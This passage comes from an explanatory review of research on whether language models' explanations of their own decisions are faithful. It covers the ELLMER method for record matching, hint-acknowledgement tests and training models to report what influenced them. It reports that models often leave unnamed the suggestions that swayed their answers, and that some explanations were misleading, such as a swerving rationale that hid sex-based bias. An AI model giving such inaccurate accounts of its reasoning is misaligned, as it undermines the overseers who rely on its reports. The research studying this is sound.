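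The gap may also come from the F1 curve, which can penalise an explanation for finding the cause of an error. If Claude rejects a true match because the prices differ, and gives the price the highest score, removing the price corrects the decision and raises F1. Claude's stated rule of giving positive scores to fields that differ would produce this pattern. The paper doesn't specify how it calculated F1 for the wrong decisions, so I would not rely on this result.

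### ELLMER uses self-reports to narrow the search

Teofili and colleagues also propose ELLMER, a hybrid method that uses self-reports to decide which parts of the input to perturb:

1. It asks the model for scores with each of the three prompts.
2. It takes the top half of the fields, or the top five words, from each answer, and keeps the ones that appear most often.
3. If the scores of these fields or words add up to less than 0.5, it adds more.
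4. It runs CERTA, LEMON or MINUN on the selected fields or words only.

Halving the number of fields reduces the search by much more than half, because eight fields can form 255 different sets to copy and four can form only 15.

ELLMER's explanations were slightly less faithful than those from the full methods, a statistically significant difference. For fields, ELLMER with CERTA averaged 0.03 to 0.06, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 for CERTA alone. ELLMER with LEMON averaged 0.09 to 0.10, compared with 0.07 to 0.09 for LEMON alone.

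The paper gives two different figures for ELLMER's saving. According to the abstract, ELLMER reduces the cost "by up to an order of magnitude", or up to tenfold. According to the results section, it uses ten to a hundred times fewer tokens (the pieces of text that providers charge for). Even a tenfold saving would leave ELLMER much more expensive than a self-report.

ELLMER's success suggests that self-reports are more informative than their faithfulness results imply. Camera records have 229 words on average, and ELLMER usually tests about five of them, but with CERTA and Claude it reached an area of 0.04 on this dataset, compared with 0.03 for CERTA alone. The self-reports must often have included the decisive words, even if they ranked them badly. If the self-reports from all three prompts leave out an important word, though, ELLMER will usually miss it too.

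### How far to trust the comparison

The test favours the post hoc methods because CERTA and LEMON compute their scores the same way the test evaluates them, by changing the input and measuring the output. A model reporting its own scores has to predict the result without seeing altered copies. The test is a fair way to choose a method for finding influential fields, but it doesn't show that self-reports are useless for other purposes. Explanations of non-matches also have little effect on F1.

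*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations, because a language model can give different answers to the same input, and even removing a comma can change its output. Teofili and colleagues reduced the variation on identical inputs by setting the models' randomness to its minimum and repeating every experiment five times. Their results varied by less than 5%, but they didn't address the effect of small changes to the input.

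Some of the paper's figures also look like copying errors. On all ten datasets, the faithfulness results for CERTA, LEMON and ELLMER on Llama are the same for fields as for words. The results for Claude's fields are identical to those for ChatGPT-5's words. The success rates of self-reported edits to fields are the same for ChatGPT-5 and Llama. The gap between self-reports and post hoc methods is too consistent to depend on these figures, but they make the paper's claim that post hoc quality is about the same for all three models less certain.

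Developers have since replaced all three models with newer ones, so the exact figures may not apply to current matchers.

### Newer models still leave out what changed their answer

Tests on newer models suggest that the problem remains. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models questions, each with a user's suggested answer, and asked the models to name any information their answers depended on. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with the suggestion present, but at most once in the four attempts without it.

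Claude Opus 5.5 acknowledged only 10% of the influential suggestions, and GPT-6.1-sol only 17%. GPT-5.5 acknowledged 55%, but it also acknowledged 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. Balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions, was between 0.50 and 0.66, compared with 0.50 for random guessing.

Answering trivia with a user's hint is different from matching records, but naming a source is easier than scoring every word. The poor results on this easier task are a reason to doubt that newer models would report accurate word scores.

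### Evidence in favour of self-explanations

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's other decisions. They asked 18 models to classify people described by a list of fields, for example as likely or unlikely to have heart disease. Other language models then predicted the decision for a similar person, who differed in at most two fields. They did this with and without the explanation of the first decision. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

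$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the gain is a third, because 10 of the 30 possible percentage points were gained. All 18 models' explanations helped, with gains of 11 to 37%. The people in this test come from real datasets, so it avoids the strange inputs created by removing parts of the input.

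Much of the gain from the explanations doesn't require self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced the explanations with ones written by a different company's model that had given the same answer. The gain fell most for the GPT-5 family, but only from 35.9% to 31.7%. The drops were small but consistent, so a model's explanations of its own decisions do seem to contain a little information that an outside model can't infer.

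Some explanations were badly misleading. In about 6 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all the predictors got the second decision wrong after reading the explanation. For instance, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve a car away from four men and into four women, and explained that it avoided taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

Evidence on whether larger models explain themselves better is mixed. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models were consistently better at finding edits that flipped their own predictions. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved with size in the open Qwen 3 family, but found no clear trend among commercial models.

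*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) also found that models did not choose arbitrarily which attributes to name as decisive. Interfering with an attribute that strongly influenced a model's choices tended to change both those choices and the attributes the model named.

### Training models to report what moved them

Removal tests can also supply training data. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, hid one word at a time to find the most influential word in each text, then trained a model to name that word. When Tulu-2 7B, an older open model, classified the sentiment of tweets, hiding the word it named flipped its prediction 12% of the time before training and 30% afterwards. In a sample of the training data, hiding the word found by the removal test flipped only 34% of predictions,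 so the trained model was close to the limit for a single word.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict how the original would answer a multiple-choice question without a hint. The copy was exactly right 83% of the time, up from 9% before training. A Llama model trained to make the same predictions about Qwen reached 58%, which again suggests that a model has some advantage in explaining itself.

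Zhou and colleagues trained four open models on their own answers, changing only the final line so that it correctly stated whether the answer depended on the suggestion. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. A simple rule that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two agree scores almost as well, at 0.76–0.89. But this rule can't separate answers that depended on the suggestion from matching answers the model would have given anyway. On answers that agreed with the suggestion, three of the trained models still scored 0.74–0.82.

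The skill doesn't automatically transfer between types of input. A model trained only on user suggestions became worse at reporting the influence of search results, with balanced accuracy falling from 0.72 to 0.53. A matcher would therefore probably need training on removals from pairs of records. This training would require many runs up front, but each explanation afterwards would take a single response.

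It is less clear what such training teaches. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), GPT-4o reported how heavily it weighted different attributes in its choices. Training on accurate reports raised the correlation between reported and actual weights from 0.46 to 0.71, even for kinds of decisions absent from the training data. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that fine-tuning that gave models new preferences in a related experiment may also have stored facts about those preferences, which the models could then recall without observing how they made a decision.

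*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) studied models trained to choose on behalf of fictional characters. It found that some could accurately report the preferences they had learned, even without being trained to report them. The parts of the network that drove the choice and the parts that drove the report were more similar in the models that reported accurately. Comparing these parts could help identify unreliable reports without rerunning the model on altered inputs, but it requires access to the model's weights.
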